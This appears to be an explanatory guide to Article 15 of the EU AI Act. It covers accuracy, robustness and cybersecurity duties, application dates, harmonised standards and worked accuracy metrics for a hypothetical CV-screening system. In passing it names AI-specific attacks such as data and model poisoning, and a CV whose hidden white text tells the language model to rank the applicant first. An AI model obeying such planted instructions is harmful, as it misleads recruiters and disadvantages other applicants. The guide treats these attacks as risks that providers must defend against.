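# Accuracy, robustness and red-teaming evidence under Article 15 of the EU AI Act

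## What Article 15 requires, of whom and from when

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts begin to apply on different dates. The Act bans some uses of AI, requires transparency about others, and reserves its strictest product requirements, including Article 15, for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and providers must declare the accuracy level in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical thresholds, so the provider has to decide what level is appropriate, test for it, and keep evidence that an authority can check.

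### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. If one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product before sale, an AI system that is the product or a safety component of it is high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as education, employment, credit and law enforcement. A system with a listed use is exempt if its provider shows that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

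A hypothetical software company sells a system that uses a language model to read CVs and cover letters, scores each applicant against a vacancy and passes a shortlist to a recruiter. The system is high-risk because Annex III lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and scoring individuals in this way is profiling.

The software company is the provider because it develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. An employer that runs the system on its own applicants is the deployer, the Act's word for anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional activity. The provider must meet Article 15. The deployer's main duty is to follow the instructions for using the system.

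An employer that puts its own name on the screening system, or substantially modifies it, becomes a provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the original company to give the new provider technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original company is exempt only if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the provider and its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs in order to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. This agreement matters a good deal to the screening company, because it probably did not train the language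 model and cannot examine the training data on its own.

### The five paragraphs

Article 15(1) sets the general rule that providers must build high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their use, and that these systems must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

*Recital 74* of the Act helps define "appropriate" by tying it to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Recitals explain a law without binding anyone, but Article 8 makes the same two criteria binding. A level appropriate for screening job applications may therefore not be appropriate for detecting tumours, and a level appropriate today may fall short once better methods become common.

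Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Recital 74 refers here to two EU directives on weighing and measuring instruments. Those directives set the largest error that an instrument such as a shop scale may show. Makers of CV screeners have no equivalent limit to look up, and paragraph 2 sets no deadline for supplying one.

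Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics. It does not name the metrics, so the provider chooses them. It covers only accuracy, but Article 13, on information for deployers, requires the instructions to cover robustness and cybersecurity as well. Recital 74 urges providers to communicate this information clearly and without misleading statements.

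Paragraph 4 deals with robustness. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its environment, in particular where the system interacts with people or other systems. Providers must take both technical and organisational measures, which may include backup and fail-safe plans. In the screening system, a simple fail-safe plan would send a human recruiter any file that the software cannot read properly.

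The same paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Suppose the screening system retrains itself on recruiters' decisions. Recruiters mostly see the applicants it has shortlisted, so the new training data repeat its earlier preferences and can reinforce a mistaken one.

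Paragraph 5 deals with cybersecurity. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must cover several kinds of attack peculiar to AI:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with pre-trained components used in training;
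- adversarial examples or model evasion, in which the attacker designs an input to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, which try to extract information about the training data or the model.

The list ends with "model flaws", which the Act does not define.

### Robustness in the Act and in research

Paragraph 4 covers robustness and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as protection against unintended causes and cybersecurity as protection against deliberate acts. On this reading, robustness includes handling a scanned CV in which text recognition has turned "C++" into "C", while cybersecurity includes handling a CV with white text on a white background that tells the language model to rank the applicant first.

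Machine-learning researchers draw the boundary differently and call a model robust if it keeps its performance when its inputs change, whatever the reason. Non-adversarial robustness covers noise and shifts in the data, and adversarial robustness covers inputs that someone has altered on purpose. The international standards in the ISO/IEC 24029 series and the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 also use "robustness" for both. A laboratory report labelled "robustness" may therefore contain evidence for two paragraphs of Article 15, which the provider has to separate.

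| Cause of the failure | Term in the Act | Term in research | In the screening system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intended it | Robustness, paragraph 4 | Non-adversarial (or corruption) robustness | Poor scans, typing errors, unfamiliar layouts |
| Someone intended it | Cybersecurity, paragraph 5 | Adversarial robustness, within the wider field of security | Hidden instructions, wording altered to fool the scoring |

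The legal division between robustness and cybersecurity is fairly recent. Nolte and colleagues trace it to the Commission's draft of the Act. The 2019 ethics guidelines by the Commission's expert group had placed resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission's 2020 white paper kept that arrangement. Recital 27 of the Act still follows the older usage. The division also doesn't match the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, whose concept of a cyber threat includes accidents. This matters because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count towards the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, and it is unclear whether those requirements then include accidental causes.

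A paragraph added to Article 42 of the AI Act in 2026 sets out a second shortcut of this kind. It applies to high-risk systems that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. If such a system fulfils that law's conditions, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The shortcut doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, and the screening company may be unable to use it if it offers its system only as an online service.

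The two paragraphs also differ in wording, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attack. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act is slightly stricter on robustness, and suggest this is because faults lie mostly within the provider's control and attackers do not. That explanation suits a factory machine better than the screening system, whose provider controls neither the scanners nor the layouts that applicants choose. The difference is probably small in practice, because "as resilient as possible" has to be read with the state of the art and with Article 9 on risk management, which allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable.

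Paragraph 4 requires organisational measures, but paragraph 5 refers only to technical solutions. Article 15 itself does not make clear whether a provider must also take organisational measures against attack, such as training its staff or restricting who may change the model.

Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment for deciding which weaknesses are specific to AI. If a weakness would disappear when the AI model was replaced with rules written by human experts, it is AI-specific. Hidden white text meets this test because a fixed rule that counts years of experience would not follow instructions in the text. A stolen administrator password is not AI-specific, but it is still a system vulnerability that the provider must deal with.

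### Systems, models and two undefined words

Article 15 applies to AI systems, while most robustness research tests models. A system includes the model and everything around it, such as the user interface, databases, sensors, network connections, and the software that prepares inputs and processes outputs. In the screening system, a converter extracts text from each PDF before the language model processes it. If the converter scrambles two-column CVs, the system will misjudge those applicants however robust the model is, and a test that feeds clean text straight to the model will not reveal the problem.

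Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider must assess each component separately and then derive the system's overall performance from the results. They rely on paragraph 5, which names training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model separately. This is somewhat thin support for a general duty, since the paragraph lists measures to take "where appropriate" and prescribes no method of assessment. Adding up component results also has a known weakness, which Nolte and colleagues touch on when they mention interdependencies. Two components can each pass and still fail together, so a provider would be wise to test the system end to end as well.

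"Lifecycle" is one of two more words in paragraph 1 that the Act leaves undefined. Article 12, on record-keeping, uses "lifetime", and it is unclear from the text whether the two mean the same thing. A lifetime might be the period in which the system operates, while a lifecycle might run from the first design to the final shutdown. The wider reading is puzzling because the Act does not apply to testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Nolte and colleagues suggest that "lifecycle" may simply mean that providers should consider accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity during design and not only at the end.

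The other word is "consistently". Researchers often measure how steady a model is by the variance of a metric over time, that is, the average squared distance of each measurement from the mean:

variance = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − ā)²

Here a₁ to aₙ are the measurements and ā is their mean. Suppose one version of the screening system agrees with expert recruiters on 91, 90 and 92 per cent of applications in three successive months, and a second version on 97, 83 and 93 per cent. Both average 91 per cent. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.8 percentage points for the first, steadier version and 5.9 for the second.

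Some variation is unavoidable because each month brings a different sample of applicants, and the Act does not specify how much is acceptable. Variance is also an imperfect measure of whether a system performs "consistently", because it rises as much with improvement as with decline and is low for a system that is always bad. A provider who uses it also needs to set a minimum level of performance.

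### Dates of application

Article 15 does not bind providers yet. Under the original Act, it would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk through a regulated product (Annex I). The screening company therefore has until 2 December 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Cooley, the delay is 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I. The legislators gave late standards and the late establishment of national authorities as their reasons.

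The amending regulation moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, and Article 15 does not apply directly to products in Section B. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that are to apply by 2 August 2028. Explanations from before July 2026, including Nolte and colleagues', still list machinery with the other regulated products. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission must adopt further delegated acts by 2 August 2027, which may limit Article 15 and neighbouring articles where a sector's own law already protects people equally well.

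A provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Most software changes often, however, and a screening company that replaces its language model with a newer one in 2028 will have trouble arguing that its design is the same.

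Systems intended for public authorities have a final date of 2 August 2030. This is more naturally read as the end of the grace period for old systems, because the European Union's amending regulation puts the date in the paragraph on systems already on the market. On that reading, a new screening system for a city council would have to comply from December 2027 like any other. Cooley instead presents the date as a special extended deadline for public-authority systems in general. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the whole Act with additions in green and deletions in red, which makes points like this easier to check.

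### Harmonised standards and where they stand

EU product law usually leaves technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that has passed through a fixed procedure, which the European Commission described in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks a recognised European standards organisation to write the standard, then reviews the result. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, a step known as citation. From then on, anyone who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the legal requirements covered by the standard, and only those, as met.

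CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised organisations, are developing the standards for the AI Act through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission's first request, in 2023, set a deadline of 30 April 2025. A new request in 2025 covered Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. The organisations missed the original deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, adopted in October 2025, to speed up the work.

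EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, is the only AI Act standard cited so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes the benefit as a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which concerns how the provider organises its work. The presumption does not extend to Article 15, so the screening company could follow EN 18286 in full and still have no presumption of conformity for the accuracy of its shortlists.

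The standards that would help with Article 15 are much less advanced. Accuracy and robustness originally shared one draft, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), but each now has its own project. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for Part 4, Accuracy, from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work. DIN gives the same date for Part 5, Robustness. Searching the catalogues by the old number can mislead, because DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract describes a standard on transparency. The title is probably a leftover, since *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, already listed Part 2 as transparency in July.

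The cybersecurity standard is further along and has a complete draft, prEN 18282. iTeh Standards offers a Slovenian edition dated 1 July 2026 (*prEN 18282*, 2026). Because the standard is still a draft, it does not create a presumption of conformity.

The accuracy and robustness standards may not be ready by 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the two projects started. A European standard takes about six years on average, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), a Romanian report on the Commission's October 2026 plan to cut the average to four. The two projects presumably build on the earlier combined draft, so they should take less time than average. Citation can also follow quickly once a standard is published, as with EN 18286, where it took about eleven weeks. Even so, a provider who waits for these standards before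 starting to test is taking a considerable risk. The Commission's plan would also let companies use some intermediate results to show conformity before a standard is complete, but Parliament and the Council have yet to agree to it.

The people who write these documents may eventually settle what "appropriate" means in practice, and there has been a dispute about how openly they work. In July 2025 a campaign group, Corporate Europe Observatory, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting and that the public could not learn whom the experts worked for. The European Commission replied that seven of its officials observe JTC 21 and that it reviews every finished standard, but that it cannot interfere in the technical content as long as the law is respected. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman's decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency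 and accountability in the adoption of* (2026), found no maladministration and called the Commission's review meaningful. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made that request public two days later. The decision does not change the status of any draft or the timetable.

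### Arguing from the state of the art

Until the Commission cites a standard for Article 15, a provider has to show that its system complies with the law itself. The provider starts from the system's intended purpose and risks, names the methods that specialists generally accept for such a system, and explains why the measured level is good enough. An authority may disagree with any of these steps, and the provider has no presumption of conformity to rely on.

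ISO/IEC 24029 and DIN SPEC 92001-2 are useful here as evidence of what specialists accept. Both are voluntary. Neither creates a presumption of conformity, and a certificate or test report that mentions them does not change that. DIN SPEC 92001-2 sets out quality requirements for the robustness of AI. ISO/IEC 24029 concerns the robustness of neural networks and has separate parts:

- Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods of assessment.
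- Part 2, a standard from 2023, sets out how to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network behaves as required for every input in a defined range.
- Part 3 is a later project on statistical methods, which estimate robustness from tests on samples.

Portail Qualité listed the ISO/IEC 24029 series as published in July 2026 without separating its parts, so that entry does not establish that Part 3 is finished. A provider who wants to rely on Part 3 should record its exact stage and edition, because a draft is weaker evidence of general acceptance than a published standard. The series also applies only to neural networks, as its title indicates. If the screening company uses a neural network to read CVs but decision trees to rank applicants, the standards cover only the reading, and the company will need other support for its tests of the ranking.

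## Choosing accuracy metrics and declaring a level

The Act uses "accuracy" more broadly than machine learning does, where it means the share of outputs that are correct. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission's request for standards defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and separates this from "statistical accuracy". The provider therefore has to choose metrics that show whether the system performs that task.

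One example is a skin cancer app advertised with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that an app could score about the same by telling every user they were healthy. If two users in a thousand had melanoma, it would be right 99.8% of the time but miss every case.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the provider's work into four decisions: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what level to accept. Each requires judging which errors matter most, so a data scientist who makes them alone is also deciding who bears the risk. The technical documentation must list the chosen metrics and explain why they suit the system.

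### From the intended purpose to a metric

The screening system marks an application suitable if its score is above a cut-off. Recruiters read the applications marked suitable and rarely open the others. A false positive (an unsuitable application marked suitable) wastes a few minutes of a recruiter's time, while a false negative (a suitable application marked unsuitable) denies someone the chance of a job, and probably nobody will notice the mistake.

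False negatives are the worse error for this purpose, so the company's main metric should be recall, the share of suitable applicants that the system finds. The company also needs to measure precision, the share of applicants marked suitable who really are, because a system that marked everyone suitable would have perfect recall but save no work.

False negatives should carry full weight even when a recruiter formally takes the decision, because a recruiter who never opens a file doesn't correct the system's errors. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance on classifying high-risk systems takes into account how much a system actually influences employment decisions.

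A different purpose would need a different metric. If recruiters read a ranked list from the top and stop after ten applications, the company should measure how many of those ten are suitable. It should decide on the metrics, the cut-off and the method of calculation before running the test, and keep a dated record of these decisions.

### Calculating the basic metrics

The company tests the system on 2,000 applications, of which recruiters have judged 400 suitable. The results form a confusion matrix, a table of correct and incorrect classifications:

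| Recruiters' judgement | System: suitable | System: unsuitable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suitable | 340 true positives | 60 false negatives | 400 |
| Unsuitable | 160 false positives | 1,440 true negatives | 1,600 |
| Total | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The definitions below follow ISO/IEC (2022), whose technical specification TS 4213 covers the performance of classifiers, systems that sort items into classes.

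| Metric | Calculation | Result | When it misleads |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Accuracy: correct classifications among all | (340 + 1,440) / 2,000 | 89.0% | One class is much larger, or one error is much worse |
| Recall: suitable applications found | 340 / 400 | 85.0% | The system marks too many applications suitable |
| Precision: applications marked suitable that are suitable | 340 / 500 | 68.0% | The share of suitable applicants differs in real use |
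| Specificity: unsuitable applications marked unsuitable | 1,440 / 1,600 | 90.0% | Unsuitable applicants are so numerous that a small error rate produces many false positives |

The 89.0% accuracy is only nine percentage points above that of a program that rejects everyone. Such a program would be right about all 1,600 unsuitable applications and score 80.0%, with a recall of zero. ISO/IEC TS 4213 warns in its introduction that unbalanced data can overstate a classifier's accuracy when the classifier favours the largest class.

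Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, corrects for the imbalance. It is 87.5% for the screening system and 50% for the program that rejects everyone. The F1 score, another common summary, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is 75.6% for the screening system. Both are useful for comparing versions, but a recruiter can't tell from either how many good applicants the system misses. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which doesn't suit a purpose where missing good applicants is the worse error.

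### Calibration

If the system shows recruiters a confidence figure, the company should also test calibration, meaning whether the confidence matches how often the system is right. Of the classifications made with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18281* (2026), a draft standard for computer vision, measures this with the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the classifications into equally wide bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

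ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of cases in bin m, n is the total number of cases, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Suppose the screening system classifies 400 applications with an average confidence of 70% and gets 65% of them right. It classifies the other 1,600 with an average confidence of 97% and gets 95% right. The error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 percentage points.

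A low calibration error doesn't make a system useful. The program that rejects everyone would be perfectly calibrated on this test if it always reported 80% confidence. The calibration error also depends on the number of bins, so the draft requires testers to state how many they used.

### False matches in biometrics

Biometric systems compare two samples, such as two face images, and decide whether they come from the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. Raising the similarity cut-off for a match lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so either figure means little unless the provider gives the other at the same cut-off.

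The false match rate is especially misleading when a system searches a large database, because each search makes many comparisons. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a search through 50,000 strangers makes 50,000 comparisons. If these are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000, or about 39%. This matters under the Act because Annex III covers remote identification, which usually involves such searches, and excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A provider of a search system should declare errors per search for a stated database size.

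The false non-match rate can also make a system look more accurate than it is, because it normally excludes people whose face or fingerprint the sensor failed to capture. The provider should report the share of these people separately.

### Who decides the right answer

All the screening figures depend on the recruiters' judgements, known as labels or ground truth. Labelling is part of data governance under Article 10, but the Act doesn't specify who should label or how to resolve disagreements, so the provider decides both and should record how it did so.

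Suppose two recruiters independently judge all 2,000 applications, each finds 400 suitable, and they disagree on 200. They agree on 90% of the applications, but two people who each picked 20% at random would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (90 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

A third recruiter settles the 200 disputes. The system's output matches the final label on 1,650 of the 1,800 undisputed applications and 130 of the 200 disputed ones, which gives the 1,780 correct classifications and 89.0% accuracy. If the third recruiter had decided every dispute the other way, the system would have had 1,720 correct classifications and 86.0% accuracy. Three percentage points of the reported accuracy therefore depend on one person's opinion. It would be better to have several people settle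 the disputes under written criteria, without seeing the system's output, and to report the results on disputed applications separately.

Even with careful labelling, the company has to decide what "suitable" should mean. If the labels are past hiring decisions, high accuracy shows that the system reproduces those decisions, including any prejudice in them. Later job performance might be a better measure, but the company would have that data only for people who were hired. Having a panel judge candidates against the job's requirements is a reasonable compromise, provided the instructions for use make clear that the metrics measure agreement with such a panel.

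### Uncertainty and the share of suitable applicants

Another 400 suitable applications would have given a somewhat different recall. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if the company repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

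With p = 0.85, n = 400 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs from 81.2% to 88.2%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same result here but fails with small groups. If the system found 20 out of 20 suitable applicants, the textbook interval would be 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would start at 83.9%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the applications are independent and resemble those the system will process. If all 2,000 came from a few vacancies, the real uncertainty would be greater, because applications for the same job tend to succeed or fail for similar reasons.

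Precision needs a further correction. In the test, 20% of applicants were suitable, but a popular vacancy may attract many more unsuitable people. If recall r and specificity s stay the same and a share q of applicants is suitable:

precision = rq / [rq + (1 − s)(1 − q)]

With 10,000 applicants of whom 5% are suitable, the system would correctly mark 425 of the 500 suitable ones. It would also mark 950 of the 9,500 unsuitable ones as suitable. Precision would be 425 / 1,375, or about 31%, less than half the 68% in the test. Overall accuracy would rise slightly, to 89.8%, while the program that rejects everyone would reach 95%.

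The company may still have good reason to include extra suitable applications in its test. A random sample of 2,000 applications from that vacancy would contain only about 100 suitable ones, and a recall of 85% measured on 100 applications has a confidence interval of 76.7% to 90.7%. Adding suitable applications narrows that interval, but the company then needs to recalculate precision for a realistic share of suitable applications. This recalculation assumes that recall and specificity will be the same for the new vacancy, which the company should check with real applicants.

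### Subgroups and individuals

An average can hide poor performance for one group. Suppose 80 of the 400 suitable applicants are aged 50 or over and the system finds 60 of them, a recall of 75.0%. It finds 280 of the 320 younger applicants, or 87.5%. The intervals, 64.5% to 83.2% and 83.4% to 90.7%, do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The company should investigate and, if it can't remove the difference, consider whether the system is fit to sell. Disclosure in the instructions would not make the difference lawful under discrimination law.

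Results for small groups need more caution. If the system finds 17 of 20 suitable applicants with foreign degrees, the recall is again 85.0%, but the interval runs from 64.0% to 94.8%. This doesn't show that the system treats the group as well as others, so the company should collect more data before suggesting that it does. It should always publish the counts. Equal recall would not rule out discrimination either, because if the panel wrongly rejected older applicants, they would be missing from the 400.

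Testing by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive personal data. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation keeps a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. According to recital 9, providers should be able to rely on this basis while they prepare, before the high-risk requirements apply.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that providers should assess performance for individuals. Its argument starts from predictive multiplicity, which means that many different models can reach similar accuracy on a task while deciding individual cases differently. If a company's model rejects an applicant, another model the company could just as easily have chosen might have accepted them.

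One proposal is to train several comparable models, for instance with different starting values or variations of the training data, and measure how much they disagree about each person. The provider would then tell deployers where disagreement is high so that a human can review those cases. If ten equally accurate versions of a recruitment screening system split six to four over an applicant, a recruiter should read that application whatever the chosen version decides.

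Their legal argument rests mainly on Article 13, which refers to performance "regarding specific persons or groups of persons". The wording partly supports them, but the duty applies only "when appropriate", and a provider writing instructions doesn't yet know who will apply. The phrase could simply mean the kinds of people on whom deployers will use the system. The method is still useful as a warning signal, but it can miss shared errors, because ten models trained on the same biased labels may agree and all be wrong.

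### Writing the declaration

The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what the instructions for use must contain. Several items bear on accuracy:

- the level of accuracy at which the provider tested and validated the system and which deployers can expect;
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level;
- when appropriate, performance for specific persons or groups, and relevant information about the training, validation and test data;
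- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately;
- any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had already planned at the initial conformity assessment.

The article treats the tested level and the expected level as the same figure. The two can differ widely for precision, as the 5% vacancy shows, so the company should give both.

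The company also has to decide which recall to declare. The measured 85.0% is the best estimate, but if the true recall is exactly that, a repeat test will come out lower about half the time, so a promise of at least 85% would be hard to defend. The company can declare the measured result with its interval or, if customers want a minimum, promise something nearer the interval's lower end, 81.2%. The Act doesn't mention intervals, but declaring 85.0% alone would mislead deployers by suggesting more certainty than the test provides.

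The invented figures would support a declaration like this:

> This system marks English-language applications for office jobs as suitable or unsuitable. The provider tested version 3.1 on 2,000 applications that nobody had used to train or adjust it. Recruiters using written job criteria judged 400 of them suitable. The system found 340 of those 400 (recall 85.0%; 95% confidence interval 81.2% to 88.2%) and correctly marked 1,440 of the 1,600 unsuitable applications (specificity 90.0%; interval 88.4% to 91.4%). Of the 500 applications it marked suitable, 340 were suitable (precision 68.0%; interval 63.8% to 71.9%). Precision depends on the share of applications that are suitable, and would be about 31% if that share were only 5%. Overall accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 80.0% for marking every application unsuitable. Recall was 75.0% for applicants aged 50 or over (60 of 80) and 87.5% for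 younger applicants (280 of 320). An "unsuitable" mark from the system is not sufficient grounds on its own for rejecting an applicant. The provider has not tested applications in other languages or for other kinds of work.

The 89% accuracy figure is correct and would probably appear in a sales brochure, but an employer who read only that figure would not learn that the system misses about one suitable applicant in seven. Article 13 requires the instructions to be complete as well as concise, so the company should put the recall near the top and leave the formulas to the technical documentation.

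### How declared figures fail

Leakage occurs when information that the system would not have in real use enters its training or testing. The most common form is overlap between training and test data. People often send almost the same CV to several employers, so a random split can put one copy in each set. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 test applications had near-copies in the training data and the system classified 297 of those correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining 1,700 would be 87.2%, and the declared 89.0% would be too high. The company can prevent this by keeping all of a person's applications in the same set. Leakage also occurs when a file already contains a note such as "interview arranged", which reveals the answer.

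An unrepresentative test can mislead even without leakage. A system tested on software engineers' CVs may perform much worse on care workers' CVs, which describe experience differently. A test set that leaves out unreadable scans gives a figure only for readable applications, and the declaration should state that restriction.

A provider can also mislead by choosing the metric after seeing the results. It might compare a new version with the old one on ten metrics and advertise the one that improved. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. TS 4213 includes the Bonferroni correction for this problem, which here would mean testing each metric at the 0.5% level. Choosing the cut-off that scores best on the test set has a similar effect, and using separate data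 is a better remedy than a statistical correction.

A well-documented gap between a developer's figure and an outside test comes from American hospitals. Epic, a supplier of medical record software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documentation. This metric is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

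Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63 when they used only scores from before the onset of sepsis. At the alert level they examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those involved sepsis, so its recall was 33% and its precision was 12%.

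Part of the gap may come from timing. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after onset, the area rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, doctors may already have ordered tests or treatment, and those orders can appear in the model's input data. A prediction that late is also of little use to a doctor. Differences in patients and in the definition of sepsis could explain some of the rest. Neither figure is simply a mistake, but a hospital needed to know how the model performed before anyone suspected sepsis, and the headline range didn't show that.

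The screening company should therefore test its system at the point when it would be used in practice, and let at least one customer repeat the test on its own applicants before release. Accuracy may still change once the system is on the market, so the company also has to monitor it then.

### What the measurement standards ask for

TS 4213 is the most useful finished document for a classifier like the screening system. It describes five steps: determine the task, specify the metrics, conduct the evaluation, collect and analyse the data, and generate the results. It separates tests that help developers tune a model from tests that estimate how the final model performs. It also covers baselines, ground truth, data leakage and statistical tests, including the McNemar test, which can compare two versions of a system on the same applications.

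| Document | Covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 | Classification | Published; confirmed as current in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 4213 | Classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | Draft; will replace the 2022 specification |
| ISO/IEC DIS 23282 | Language processing | Draft; also a draft European standard |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Draft; publication planned for March 2027 |
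| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy of AI systems in general | Project started in August 2026 |

ISO/IEC lists the successor to TS 4213 as in its enquiry phase, when national standards bodies comment on a complete draft. The successor's wider scope will help providers whose systems don't sort things into classes. A regression system, for instance, predicts a quantity such as a salary, so the size of an error matters more than the number of right answers.

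The draft on language, ISO/IEC 23282, will probably matter most to the screening company. The contents list published by DIN (2026) includes automated metrics, protocols for human evaluation and methods for individual language tasks. It lists accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for categorising texts. For ranking, it lists versions of precision and recall that count only the first K results, which would suit a system that orders applicants. SFS's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026) shows that the Finnish comment period ended on 4 November 2026, so the text may still change.

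CEN-CENELEC's computer vision draft is stricter about calculation. Where classes are unbalanced, it requires evaluators to use balanced accuracy, a weighted metric or another established remedy. It also requires every quantitative metric to be fully reproducible, and recommends test data that are statistically representative of real operating conditions. It rejects using one metric for every vision task. CEN's *prEN 18281* entry lists the draft as not harmonised under the AI Act. The screening company could still borrow the draft's rules on imbalance and reproducibility, which also make sense for text.

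These documents are unlikely to settle whether 85% recall is enough. The vision draft is due to include background material on the typical range of each metric, which helps with interpretation but doesn't set a pass mark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards to deal with procedure and leave the difficult value judgements to providers and, ultimately, the authorities. The company will therefore have to defend its 85% by comparing the system with alternatives, such as a keyword filter and recruiters working without the system, on the same test set.

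### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

The Commission has a duty to encourage benchmarks, but so far this has led mostly to research and calls for projects. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether anyone was developing the benchmarks that Article 15(2) describes.

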